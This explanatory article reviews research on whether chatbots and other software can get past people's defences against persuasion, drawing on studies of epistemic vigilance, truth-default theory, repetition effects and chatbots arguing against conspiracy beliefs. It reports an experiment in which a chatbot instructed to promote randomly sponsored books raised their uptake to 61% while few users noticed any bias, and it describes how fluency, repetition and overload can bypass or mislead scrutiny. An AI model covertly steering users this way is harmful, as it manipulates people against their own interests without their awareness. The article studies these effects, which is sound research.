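# Software persuasion and human defences against influence

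## What is the claim about software and human defences?

Software persuasion is any change in people's beliefs, attitudes or choices that a computer program causes, whether it is a chatbot, news feed, search engine or writing assistant. People have long had ways of judging whom and what to believe, but researchers disagree about how well these work on programs. Suppose a salesman, a billboard and a chatbot each recommend the same vacuum cleaner to a shopper. She knows the salesman earns a commission, and she can watch his face when she asks about spare parts. She can't question the billboard, but she knows the manufacturer paid for it. The chatbot asks whether she has a dog, takes account of the three flights of stairs she mentioned last week, and suggests the light model that copes with hair, but she sees no sign of whether anyone paid for the suggestion.

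*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a similar experiment with books. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the titles in a real catalogue as sponsored, then let frequent e-book readers choose a title. On an ordinary search page that listed sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% of participants chose one, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot that showed sponsored titles first but described them neutrally, only slightly more did, 26.8%. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored titles, 61.2% chose one, and fewer than a quarter of those participants reported noticing any bias. Because sponsorship was random, the sponsored titles were no more likely than the others to suit a reader.

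### The argument in six premises

Writers who worry about results like this seldom set out their whole argument in one place. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. People have defences against influence. Some evolved and some are learned. They include epistemic vigilance (the mental processes that check communicated information for reasons to doubt the source or the content) and persuasion knowledge (what people have learned about who tries to persuade them, why and by what tactics, and how to respond).
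2. These defences are tuned to human communicators whom people meet in person.
3. Software lacks the cues that trigger the defences, or sends cues that people misread.
4. Software adapts to the individual.
5. So software can change beliefs more subtly than advertising or propaganda can.
6. Knowing this, or being well trained, may not help.

*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) gives much of the reasoning behind the third premise. On this account, vigilance consists of looking for reasons to doubt, so people provisionally accept a message that gives them none. A salesman's commission and a politician's wish for votes are both reasons to doubt. A chatbot shows no comparable stake, although the company that runs it may well have one. On adaptation, *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) points out that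 a chatbot can change its approach according to what the user has just said and, over a long exchange, influence someone in steps too small to notice.

Burtell and Woodside (2023) point out in *Artificial Influence* that the US Federal Trade Commission does not evaluate "puffery", such as a claim to be the best product ever, presumably because customers recognise a boast when an advertiser makes it. But customers may take the same boast much more seriously from a personal assistant they trust.

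The argument has weaknesses even before anyone tests it. Its conclusion combines how little people notice persuasion with how much it changes their minds, which need separate evidence. A shopper may see exactly what a persuader is doing and still change her mind a good deal, or she may change it slightly without noticing. Advertising and propaganda are also an easy standard to beat because most attempts at mass persuasion fail, as Maynard notes, following Hugo Mercier. The premise about meeting in person also fits poorly with the history of advertising. Over the twentieth century, people learned to discount posters and commercials whose makers they had never met, so they may learn to discount chatbots too, a possibility Maynard leaves open.

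### A weak version and a strong one

The weak version of the argument is that people misread some of the cues software gives, and so believe some programs more than their accuracy warrants. This could be a serious problem or a minor one. The strong version is that anyone with enough data and computing power can make almost anyone believe almost anything. An experiment in which people overrate a fluent wrong answer supports the weak version but gives almost no support to the strong one. Evidence for the strong version would have to show that an operator can greatly shift people's beliefs on matters they care about, in any direction the operator chooses, and for long enough to affect what they do.

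The 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion* gives a concrete test for something close to this claim. An AI would count as highly competent at persuasion if, after talking to it for as long as they liked, about half of people trusted it above their other sources for the next few days, despite being warned beforehand that it might lie and could fake its sources. The essay gives a 15% chance that this happens at least a year before AI can plan strategically over long periods, though it calls its figures "very made-up". Its main reason for doubt is evolutionary. Being easy to manipulate would have badly harmed our ancestors, so natural selection should have left few easy ways for an untrusted stranger to change someone's important decisions in a short conversation. By contrast, the essay compares the likely influence of months with an AI companion to that of a charismatic, opinionated spouse.

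Burtell and Woodside argue that humanity could lose some control of its own future if AI systems became more persuasive than, say, 99% of humans. People's beliefs might then come to follow the systems' outputs, and so depend on the few who administer the systems or on whatever the systems have an incentive to promote. Burtell and Woodside count as AI persuasion any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, even unintentionally, as when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. They give reasons both for and against expecting AI to be more persuasive than humans. A program can draft many replies and send the most persuasive, and it doesn't tire. But it has no body and no first-hand experience, such as having eaten at a restaurant it recommends, and people often distrust new technology.

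That condition looked remote in early 2023. It looks less remote now that *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has reported experiments in which AI raised more real money for charity than professional canvassers did. Still, being more persuasive than an expert in one conversation is far from controlling what people believe.

In *Persuasion Tools*, a post labelled as speculation, Kokotajlo (2020) expected progress in persuasion tools to be "gradual and slow", with defences also improving but societies reasoning moderately worse overall. The tools range from software that tests advertisements to chatbots retrained to spread an ideology. The full text, on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, does not rule out more extreme outcomes. It argues that small gains matter, and that a tool that made a group's ideas spread 10% more readily would be a big deal. It also suggests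 that defences might fall behind because software can learn continuously from the whole population, whereas the past propagandists people grew wise to learned slowly from noisy and delayed signals.

A 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum makes the strong version of the claim. It likens the mind to a computer with security holes unknown to its owner, and argues that companies and governments with behavioural data on millions of people can find those holes by automated trial and error, and probably did so years ago. The post offers little direct evidence and reports no experiment that measured how far anyone's beliefs moved. It places the burden of proof on those who think minds are safe. It also concedes that a world in which such technology had already succeeded would look much like a world without it, so readers can't tell from appearances which one they live in.

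### Bypass, misreading and overload

The vacuum cleaner example also shows three ways a defence can fail. In bypass, a message changes a belief without triggering the defence that would have questioned it. For example, the shopper would have discounted the recommendation from a salesman, but it doesn't occur to her that somebody may have paid the chatbot's operator for it. In misreading, the defence is active, but she mistakes a feature of the software for a sign of trustworthiness. She asks herself whether the chatbot knows about vacuum cleaners, notices how precise and well organised the answer is, and concludes that it must, as she reasonably might with a person. In overload, she is suspicious and willing to check, but the chatbot produces a dozen claims about suction, filters and repair rates in the time she needs to look up one.

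Maynard writes of bypass, but much of what the paper describes, such as people mistaking fluency for knowledge, is a misreading of cues. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) argues more clearly for misreading. It holds that vigilance checks every message and that nobody can switch it off, but that the cues it relies on can mislead. Human speakers who are fluent and confident but wrong damage their reputations over time, which makes confidence a useful cue. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, writes just as confidently when the content is wrong. A reader who thinks real science sounds technical will then take its jargon as a sign of quality.

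The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A reminder that someone may have paid for the advice could be enough when software bypasses a person's defences. It should help less when the person is already judging the source but relying on a cue that has lost its meaning. Someone facing overload needs time or help with checking more than another warning.

All of these differ from what El-Sayed and colleagues call rational persuasion, which is influence through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether different facts would have changed the person's mind. If the shopper picks the light model because it weighs four kilos and she has stairs to climb, learning that it weighs nine would change her mind. If the polish of the answer persuaded her, an equally polished false answer would have persuaded her too.

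El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation, which exploits mental shortcuts and biases or misrepresents information. They divide manipulation into "reason-bypassing" influence, which works outside a person's awareness, and "reason-countering" influence, which stirs emotions or desires that the person consciously feels, even against their better judgement. They acknowledge that manipulation and rational persuasion are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound research on exercise and also shames the client about their body. The sponsored books are a different hard case because a chatbot could describe every title accurately and still steer people by choosing which titles to praise. Whether influence is rational or manipulative also doesn't determine whether its outcome is good. Sound reasons can lead someone to serve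 a nutritious meal to a child whose allergy nobody mentioned, and advice that bypassed every defence may be correct.

### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

In a typical experiment, participants first rate their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). The researchers then assign them at random, some to a persuasive message or conversation and the rest to a control group, which receives nothing or chats about an unrelated topic. Everyone then rates the statement again. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a large British study of chatbots, defines the persuasive effect in the usual way:

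effect = average rating afterwards in the treatment group − average rating afterwards in the control group

If both groups start at 50, and the treatment group ends at 61 and the control group at 52, the effect is 9 points. Without the control group, the researchers would have attributed all 11 points to the message, including the 2 that came from whatever makes people answer differently the second time. The earlier ratings show whether the groups started at the same level.

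An effect of 9 points is an average. Everyone may have moved by 9 points, or one person in ten by 90, so it should not be read as 9% of people changing their minds. Studies also define persuasion differently. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) uses the same kind of slider but counts movement towards the midpoint as positive, so a person who goes from 20 to 40 and another who goes from 80 to 60 both score +20, even though the average of their ratings stays at 50.

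A rating taken minutes after a conversation doesn't show how long the change lasts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained a month later. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, only about 14% of the AI's effect on attitudes remained when researchers contacted participants again.

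Ratings are also a poor guide to what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk to 14,779 UK adults about real petitions. In the second of their two studies, the conversations raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the correlation between how much a version of the chatbot changed attitudes and how many signatures it gained was only 0.05 across fifteen versions in the first study and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few versions, the studies could have missed a moderate link. Still, attitudes shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. The researchers also paid everyone to take part, and outside a paid survey many people would close the chat window.

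The most awkward omission for the argument about human defences is how the software influenced people. A shift of 9 points could come from sound evidence, a misread cue or an unnoticed nudge. To tell these apart, researchers have to vary the evidence, the cues or the disclosure separately, or question participants directly, as Salvi and colleagues did when they asked whether the system had seemed biased and which books it had favoured.

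## How do people decide whom and what to believe?

Speakers and listeners often want different things. The listener hopes to learn something true and useful, while the speaker wants to influence the listener, and a falsehood may do that better than the truth. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) base their account of human defences on this difference. Deception could wipe out the benefits of listening to one another. Yet people rely on each other's word all the time, so they must choose whom to trust well enough to benefit on average. Sperber and colleagues conclude that the ability to check messages evolved together with the ability to communicate.

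"Epistemic Vigilance" compares vigilance to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians don't fear each other, but they monitor where others are heading, mostly without noticing, and pay closer attention when somebody seems absent-minded or aggressive.

### Checks on the source and on the content

A reliable source has to know the answer (competence) and be willing to share it (benevolence). Both vary with the subject and the occasion. Sperber and colleagues give the example of a friend who is reliable about Japanese prints, except when she is selling one. Judging a source afresh for each subject and occasion takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression of how trustworthy someone is, or on whether that person has been right before.

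To understand a remark, a listener has to recall some of what he knows about its subject. Sperber and colleagues propose that vigilance uses the same knowledge to check the remark's content, so the check would take little extra effort. If the remark contradicts what he knows, the listener has to reject it or revise his own beliefs. When a drunk in the street reports a white elephant round the corner, the listener dismisses the report. When Gil, who looks about 22, says he is 29, the listener corrects his own guess. The choice is harder when a trusted friend says Gil must be over thirty, because the listener then has to lower his confidence either in her or in his own eyes. This check can only catch a conflict with something the listener knows and happens to think of, so a shopper who knows nothing about vacuum cleaners has little basis for detecting a false claim about suction.

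A speaker who expects doubt can offer reasons. In another of their examples, Andy remarks that Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend, and Barbara replies that Steve has been visiting New York a lot. She wants Andy to infer from the visits that Steve has a girlfriend, rather than take her word for it. A good argument can therefore persuade people who don't trust the person making it, though Andy may still have to take Barbara's word for the visits. Similarly, when a chatbot supports a neat argument with figures its user can't check, the user may still have to take the chatbot's word for the figures.

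On this account, listeners check what they hear while they work out what it means. A listener works out what the speaker would mean if the remark were true and worth hearing. This requires tentative trust, but the listener hasn't yet accepted the remark.

Some of these abilities appear very early. Sperber and colleagues review experiments in which 16-month-old infants noticed when someone misused a familiar word, and two-year-olds often tried to correct statements they thought were false. In a common design, a child watches one informant name familiar things correctly and another get them wrong, then chooses which to believe about something new. Three-year-olds tend to choose the accurate one. They also prefer well-meaning informants and consider what others have told them about an informant's character. Most three-year-olds also trusted their own eyes over a series of adults who all gave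 the same wrong answer. By four, children can predict that a dishonest informant will say something false, even though such informants usually present themselves as kind and knowledgeable. However, putting a good informant beside a bad one makes the choice easy, whereas someone who asks a single chatbot has nothing to compare it with.

### An illustration: what trust does to the same words

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the judgement of the source. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain vacuum cleaner is the quietest on the market, and then hears someone say that it is. An honest and informed source would say so with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.1 if it were false. An interested source, such as a seller, would say so regardless. If *t* is the listener's estimate of the chance that the source is honest and informed, then

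chance of hearing the claim if it is true = 0.9*t* + (1 − *t*)

chance of hearing the claim if it is false = 0.1*t* + (1 − *t*)

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the new belief:

new belief = (0.3 × chance if true) ÷ (0.3 × chance if true + 0.7 × chance if false)

| Trust in the source (*t*) | Chance of hearing the claim if true | Chance of hearing it if false | New belief |
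|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30.0% |
| 20% | 0.98 | 0.82 | 33.9% |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.19 | 67.2% |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 79.4% |

The claim raises the listener's belief by 3.9 percentage points at 20% trust and by 37.2 points at 90% trust, nearly ten times as much. It also lowers the listener's trust in the source, because the listener thought the claim unlikely and an honest source would seldom make it. Trust that started at 20% falls to about 8%, and trust that started at 90% falls to about 75%.

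Now suppose the source is a seller, and the listener has wrongly put the chance of honesty at 90%. The seller would have praised the machine anyway, so the praise carried no information, yet the listener's belief has more than doubled. The listener misread the source but made no error in the arithmetic. The philosopher Dan Williams makes a similar point in Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*. People who trust the wrong sources or see a misleading selection of evidence can reason well and still end up wrong, so a false belief doesn't show that anything bypassed their reason.

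### The case that people are not gullible

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who worked with Sperber on *Epistemic Vigilance*, thinks people are too hard to influence rather than too easy. In Reason's *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, he argues against the idea of an arms race in which liars become more cunning and listeners more suspicious, which assumes our ancestors started out gullible. The behaviour of other apes suggests they started out distrustful. In the interview *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, he notes that a chimpanzee generally ignores a person who points to where something is, and he thinks this is because chimpanzees have little reason to trust each other. Human babies understand pointing soon after their first birthday. Mercier thinks vigilance evolved because people who could check what they heard could safely accept more of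 it.

Mercier compares communication with diet. A koala eats only eucalyptus leaves, and only if they are attached to a branch. Rats and humans will try almost anything that looks edible, so they also need ways to learn which foods make them ill. Mercier calls the corresponding abilities in communication "open vigilance".

If vigilance is the latest weapon in an arms race, people who lose it through exhaustion or distraction should become gullible. Mercier's view predicts that they should instead fall back on an older conservatism and become more stubborn. He cites the American prisoners whom their captors supposedly brainwashed during the Korean War. Of about 4,400 captives, only 23, or half a percent, chose to go to China. Mercier suspects that none of them was a real convert, since they had collaborated in the camps and expected a court martial at home. He also points out that the famous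 early experiments with "drink Coke" messages, flashed too briefly for cinema audiences to notice, were made up, and that real experiments since then have found no meaningful effect on behaviour.

But a prison camp is a poor model for a chatbot. Mercier himself says that interrogators do better when they build trust and draw a suspect into discussion, which is much closer to what a chatbot does. In the interview he adds that people nearly always move in the expected direction when they hear a good argument based on facts or on an authority they trust, though perhaps not as far as the persuader would like. On his view, chatbots could therefore change a lot of minds, provided they do it through trust or argument, but the trust might be undeserved and the arguments unsound.

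Mercier also allows for influence where little is at stake. Shoppers choosing between nearly identical toothpastes may well respond to shelf position or an appealing advertisement without being gullible. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*, a critical review of his book *Not Born Yesterday*, accepts this but objects that such influence also creates openings for manipulation and deception. The sponsored e-books could be such a case, since a reader with no strong preference among the titles loses little by following the chatbot's suggestion, while the company that sells them could gain a great deal.

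He also distinguishes beliefs that guide people's actions from beliefs that have few practical consequences. Most of those who accused Hillary Clinton's aides of abusing children in a pizza restaurant did no more than leave it one-star reviews, but people who know that children are in danger do not behave that way. A higher rating on a 0 to 100 scale could reflect either kind of belief.

### Is belief the default?

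In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine holds that people believe others unless something triggers suspicion. Without a trigger, they don't even consider that a statement might be false. Levine thinks this is sensible, because most people are honest most of the time and nobody could get through a day of questioning every remark. As a result, a lie usually succeeds if nothing triggers suspicion. Levine began to think this way after an early experiment in which he and a colleague made participants highly suspicious and found that they still leaned towards belief. In *When to believe lies*, he reports the same tendency across hundreds of studies in which people knew that some speakers might be lying, and did only slightly better than chance at telling which.

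Learning that someone may have a motive to lie can make people doubt them. *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings* reports an experiment in which people judged three statements about sexual harassment. Most participants who had no background information thought all three were true. Those who learned of a possible motive to lie were less inclined to believe the statements, unless a statement was of high quality, meaning it had many of the features psychologists associate with genuine accounts, such as detail. This may matter for software because an LLM can add detail to a false account as easily as to a true one.

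Levine drew on experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, which seemed to show that people believe a statement first and need extra effort to disbelieve it. Participants read statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. If they were distracted when FALSE appeared, they later tended to remember the statement as true. *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection* applies this to lying and argues that people who aren't paying full attention are easier to fool, the opposite of what Mercier predicts.

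Sperber and colleagues reply that nothing follows from learning that a Monishna isn't a star, so participants had no reason to put effort into it. When other researchers ran a similar experiment with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. Mercier adds that people's first reaction to "soft soap is edible" is to reject it, because they already know something about soap. Sperber and colleagues also ask how people could recognise a trigger unless some part of the mind was already looking out for one.

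That objection has force, but the two theories are more similar in practice than they sound. Both predict that people will accept a message that gives them no reason to doubt it. They differ more over unfamiliar claims from unfamiliar sources, where Levine expects belief and Mercier expects resistance. The evidence on this depends on the setting. People who watch strangers talk lean towards belief, but people judging news and other online information can lean towards disbelief. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis, a pooled analysis of many studies, in which more than 190,000 participants rejected true information more often than they accepted false information.

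In *ALIED* (2015), Street argues that people use specific clues about a statement when they have good ones, and otherwise rely on what they know about similar situations. This account fits both results. Someone who has dealt mostly with honest acquaintances will lean towards belief, while someone scrolling through a feed full of junk will lean towards doubt. How far people trust a chatbot by default would then depend on what they think it resembles. In *Automated Trust* (2026), Levine applies his theory to AI, beginning with students who used references that an AI had made up. On his theory, it would not have occurred to them to check that the references existed.

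### Why easy and repeated claims feel truer

People also respond to how easy a statement is to take in, though this tells them little about the speaker or the evidence. Psychologists call this ease fluency. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains that ease is sometimes a fair clue, because a coherent argument is easier to follow than a muddled one. But a statement is also easier to read when the print is clearer or the reader has seen it before. People notice the feeling of ease more readily than its cause, and take the feeling as a sign of truth.

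In experiments, repeating a statement makes people believe it more. Repetition shouldn't change belief when it adds no evidence, as when the seller in the illustration above repeats the praise for the vacuum cleaner. Participants typically read statements that few people could confidently call true or false, and later rate the same statements mixed with new ones. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 such studies with 31,184 participants. People rated repeated statements as truer by 0.37 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings spread around their average. If the standard deviation were 20 points on a 0 to 100 scale, that would be about 7 points. This figure is corrected for small studies with weak effects, which the pattern of results suggested were missing from the record. Results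 varied a great deal between studies. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, note that earlier experiments found the effect in children as well as adults, and after delays of up to a month.

*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) reports that repetition makes false statements seem truer even to people who know better. Researchers used to assume that people who know the Pacific is the largest ocean, for example, would not be swayed by hearing again that it is the Atlantic. The climate study likewise found that repetition made climate-sceptical claims seem truer to people who endorse climate science. However, a false claim can seem slightly truer to someone who still rejects it. Ye and colleagues also note that repetition doesn't reliably make extremely implausible statements seem truer.

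*Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) concludes from four experiments that repeating a statement also makes its source seem more believable. A source could therefore gain credibility by making the same claim twice.

Ye and colleagues found that the effect of repetition on belief varied with what task people were doing when they first saw a claim, how long they saw it, and whether anything marked it as true or false. They suggest that judging a claim's accuracy straight away could weaken the later influence of repetition. In one experiment they describe, labelling a claim "disputed" did little, but labelling it "false" removed the effect.

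These results complicate Mercier's case but don't overturn it. The average effect is small, and in ordinary life a claim that several independent people repeat is more likely to be true than one that only one person makes. But repetition can mislead people when it comes from a single source, and so can ease of reading when it comes from an LLM's polished prose, although an experiment with repeated trivia can't show how much such prose adds to belief.

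### Recognising persuasion, and resisting pressure

People consider a speaker's motives as well as whether a claim is true. In 1994 the consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model, in which a person facing a persuader draws on what she knows about the topic, the persuader and persuasion in general. Recognising a tactic changes what it means to her. A shop assistant's compliment on a coat is pleasant until the customer decides that he says it to everyone, and after that she may discount his opinion of the shoes as well. She may still buy the coat. Friestad and Wright were describing how people cope with persuasion in pursuit of their own goals, which doesn't always mean resisting it.

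Maynard suggests that talking to an AI may not activate this knowledge, partly because people see the exchange as getting help. Researchers have since tested whether warnings make up for that.

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that when people feel someone is threatening their freedom to choose, they become motivated to restore it, often by wanting the forbidden option more or doing the opposite of what they were told. This response is called reactance. It can lead a patient to ignore sound medical advice because the doctor was bossy. Reactance can therefore protect people from a pushy salesman without improving their discernment, the ability to accept sound messages and reject unsound ones. It also depends on feeling pushed, and a chatbot that asks a shopper about her dog and her stairs, then offers two models and lets her choose, gives her little reason to feel that way, even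 if it chose which two models to show her.

### Which defences can change

These defences developed among humans, which matters less if they can adjust quickly. Maynard thinks that people are probably born with some sensitivity to eye contact, hesitation, warmth and competence, but learn from their culture to distrust salespeople, advertising and political speeches. An evolved habit might take thousands of years to change, whereas a learned one can change within a few years. It is hard to tell which habits are evolved and which are learned. Children check sources from an early age, which fits an evolved basis, but even a three-year-old has had three years to learn from other people.

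Even the response to fluency seems partly learned. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants who had come to associate fluency with falsehood rated repeated statements as less true, the reverse of the usual effect. If people can relearn such a basic cue in an experiment, they might also learn that polished prose from a chatbot is weak evidence of its accuracy.

To learn whom to believe, people have to find out when they were wrong. Customers learned to discount boasts in advertisements partly by trying the products. Users have good reason to trust a chatbot that is usually right, but that trust makes its occasional errors easier to miss. They can test a recipe it gives them by cooking it, but may never find out whether its account of a tax proposal was correct.

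## Do these defences depend on meeting face to face?

For most of human history, anyone who wanted to persuade someone had to stand within earshot. Writing is only about five thousand years old. Language is far older, and people long used it in small groups where everyone knew one another. A listener could see who was speaking, ask him questions and remember whether he had misled her before. If she caught him lying, she could tell the others, and he might lose the help of neighbours he needed. This history is the main reason to think people's defences are tuned to communicators they meet in person.

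Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, describes a related argument by the communication researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass. They argued that people evolved quick, automatic responses to rich social behaviour in a world where only living creatures, mostly humans, showed it. They thought a few decades with computers was far too short a time for people to evolve different responses.

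The small-group argument fails to distinguish between several conditions that occurred together. In a village, the speaker was present, familiar, open to questions and liable to face consequences for lying. Some defences don't need all of these conditions. A reader can check a letter against what she already knows, or notice a gap in its reasoning, without meeting the writer. Other defences may depend on just one condition, and experiments can test the conditions separately.

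### Watching the speaker adds little

People learn very little about a speaker's honesty from his face, voice and posture, which suggests that these defences don't depend on presence. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) pooled 206 reports in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, typically from a statement of less than a minute. The judges averaged 54% correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of the true statements and only 47% of the lies. Fewer than one in seven groups of judges averaged above 60%.

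| How people encountered the speaker | Statements they judged true | Judgements they got right |
|---|---|---|
| Picture without sound | 52.2% | 50.5% |
| Sound without picture | 58.8% | 53.0% |
| Picture and sound | 56.3% | 54.0% |
| Observed the speaker talking to someone else | 55.5% | 54.1% |
| Talked with the speaker themselves | 65.3% | 52.3% |

These averages come from different sets of studies, so small gaps between the rows mean little. The 65% also falls to about 62% after Bond and DePaulo adjust for other differences between the studies. But experiments that compared the conditions directly had similar results. People who talked with the speaker were more inclined to believe him than onlookers were, and were not significantly better at catching his lies. People who only read a transcript judged about as accurately as people who saw and heard the speaker, and they believed less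 of what he said.

A shopper who watches the salesman's face when she asks about spare parts gains less than she probably thinks, partly because people look for the wrong signs of lying. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact. Bond and DePaulo argue that most liars find their own lies easy to excuse, so they feel little shame and don't fidget or look away as people expect. A speaker desperate to be believed may well look tormented whether or not he is telling the truth.

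However, these experiments leave out most of what a villager would have relied on. The judges had to decide immediately and knew nothing about the speaker's motives. Bond and DePaulo point out that outside the laboratory, people seldom say they discovered a lie from the liar's behaviour. They tend to find out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or other people. Familiarity also helps a little. Judges who had already seen a speaker were right 55.9% of the time, against 52.3% for those who hadn't.

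The psychologist Paul Ekman, whose work Bond and DePaulo review, blames people's failure to spot lies partly on "poor evolutionary preparation". This seems to conflict with the claim that evolution equipped people to deal with speakers in person, but both can be true if lies in a small group usually came out anyway. People who could compare stories and shun a liar would have had little need to detect lies from a speaker's face.

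### Presence can weaken resistance

Meeting in person can even make people easier to influence. In the first experiment in *Ask in Person* (Roghanizad and Bohns, 2016), 45 students each asked ten strangers at their university to fill in a questionnaire without pay. Students who asked face to face got an average of 7.15 acceptances out of ten, while those who asked by email got 0.21, or about one for every fifty requests. Beforehand, both groups had expected about five acceptances.

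An unanswered email isn't necessarily a refusal, since the recipient may never have opened it. The second experiment partly dealt with this problem. People who had already agreed to fill in a questionnaire for a dollar were then asked to correct the grammar in a document for free. About 78% agreed in person and 35% by email, although the email figure is based on answers from only 44 people. Those who met the requester also reported more trust in him and sympathy for him, though he was a stranger to both groups.

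*For best results, ask in person instead of over Zoom* (Catt, 2021) reports a follow-up by the same researchers. Asking in person again worked best, and a video or phone call worked better than an email or text.

Doing someone a favour is different from believing a claim, and part of the gap reflects how easy it is to ignore an email. Still, if people's defences worked best face to face, they should have been more guarded with the stranger in front of them. Instead, they were more suspicious of the email, perhaps because they had learned what strangers who email them usually want.

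### Do people treat computers as company?

Presence might also matter if people respond to a program as though somebody were there. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviews experiments in which people "mindlessly apply social rules and expectations to computers", including gender stereotypes. Reeves and Nass held that everyone does this automatically, whatever their age or knowledge. The claim became known as "computers are social actors".

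A teacher who asks a student to rate her lesson usually gets a kinder answer than a colleague who asks on her behalf. In one of the founding experiments, published in 1994, Nass and his colleagues tested whether students would show a computer the same courtesy. Students read 20 facts about American culture on a computer and then took a test. The program told every student that they had got eight of the twelve questions right, and displayed messages praising its own teaching. Ten students then rated the program on the same computer, and ten on an identical computer in the next room. The program never called itself "I", and it had no face or voice.

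The ratings covered 21 items, with adjectives such as "competent", "friendly" and "fair". Students who answered on the same computer gave an average of 5.6 on the resulting index, and those who answered next door gave 4.5. The first group seemed to raise their ratings out of politeness to the computer, although all the students used computers every day and many wrote programs.

Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 people, using the original scripts, and the average was 5.7 on both computers. With only ten students in each group, the original difference could have been partly luck. Heyselaar instead favours the explanation that people treat a technology socially only while it is new. In the early 1990s, even daily computer users mostly wrote documents and emails, and a program that commented on its own performance was a novelty. Earlier studies with other machines gave mixed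 results that roughly fit this pattern. For example, people responded socially to a talking navigation system in 2005 but not to robots in 2021.

Heyselaar also suggests that people may now assume all computers are connected, and that participants were therefore polite to both computers. That would explain why both averages were close to the polite score from 1994 rather than the franker one. The replication therefore doesn't settle whether people have stopped being polite to computers. But if the novelty explanation is right, the response faded within a generation, even though Reeves and Nass thought it was ancient and fixed. That would make it harder to argue that evolution has left people unable to adjust to software.

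Chatbots may be new enough to restart the process. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) accepts the failed replication but predicts that people will apply social rules to chatbots, which send much richer social signals than a 1990s desktop. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes a revised version of the theory, in which frequent users of such systems gradually learn separate habits for dealing with machines.

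A program doesn't always become more persuasive when people treat it like a person. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on transcripts of a chatbot arguing with people about conspiracy theories they believed. Some users dismissed the chatbot much as they might dismiss a naive acquaintance. One complained that it saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows", and another that it believed whatever anyone told it.

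### The same arguments from a person and from a machine

Researchers can also keep the persuader the same and change only what people think they are talking to. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, recruited 955 people who each described a belief that most experts would reject. About half of the beliefs were conspiracy theories. Everyone then had a short text conversation with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue against the belief using facts and evidence. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an expert.

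Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5. It made no significant difference whether people were told they were talking to an AI or an expert, or whether the chatbot wrote in a more human style. Of those told they were talking to an expert, 45% clearly described a human in their comments afterwards, while 21% suspected an AI, but leaving out the doubters didn't change the result. Neither group could see a face, so the experiment can't show that physical presence is irrelevant. It does suggest that people didn't resist more strongly when they thought they were talking to a human.

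*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method but got a different result. Its 554 British and American participants had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine, and those in the two debate groups argued with a chatbot about a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points if they knew the chatbot was an AI and by about 13 if they thought it was a human, such as a trainee social worker. Confidence hardly changed in a control group that chatted about the fire service.

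Some of that gap may exist because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, so those who remained in that group may have been the most trusting. Ballot and colleagues also suggest that the topic mattered more to their participants and that people had become warier of AI since the earlier experiment.

Four Stanford experiments, reported in *Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025), instead found that people were more open to an opposing view when they thought it came from an AI rather than a person. Participants read a message that argued against their own position on a policy, and the researchers told them that either a person or an AI had written it. Those who thought an AI had written it were also more willing to share the message and look for more information, and they felt less hostile to the other side.

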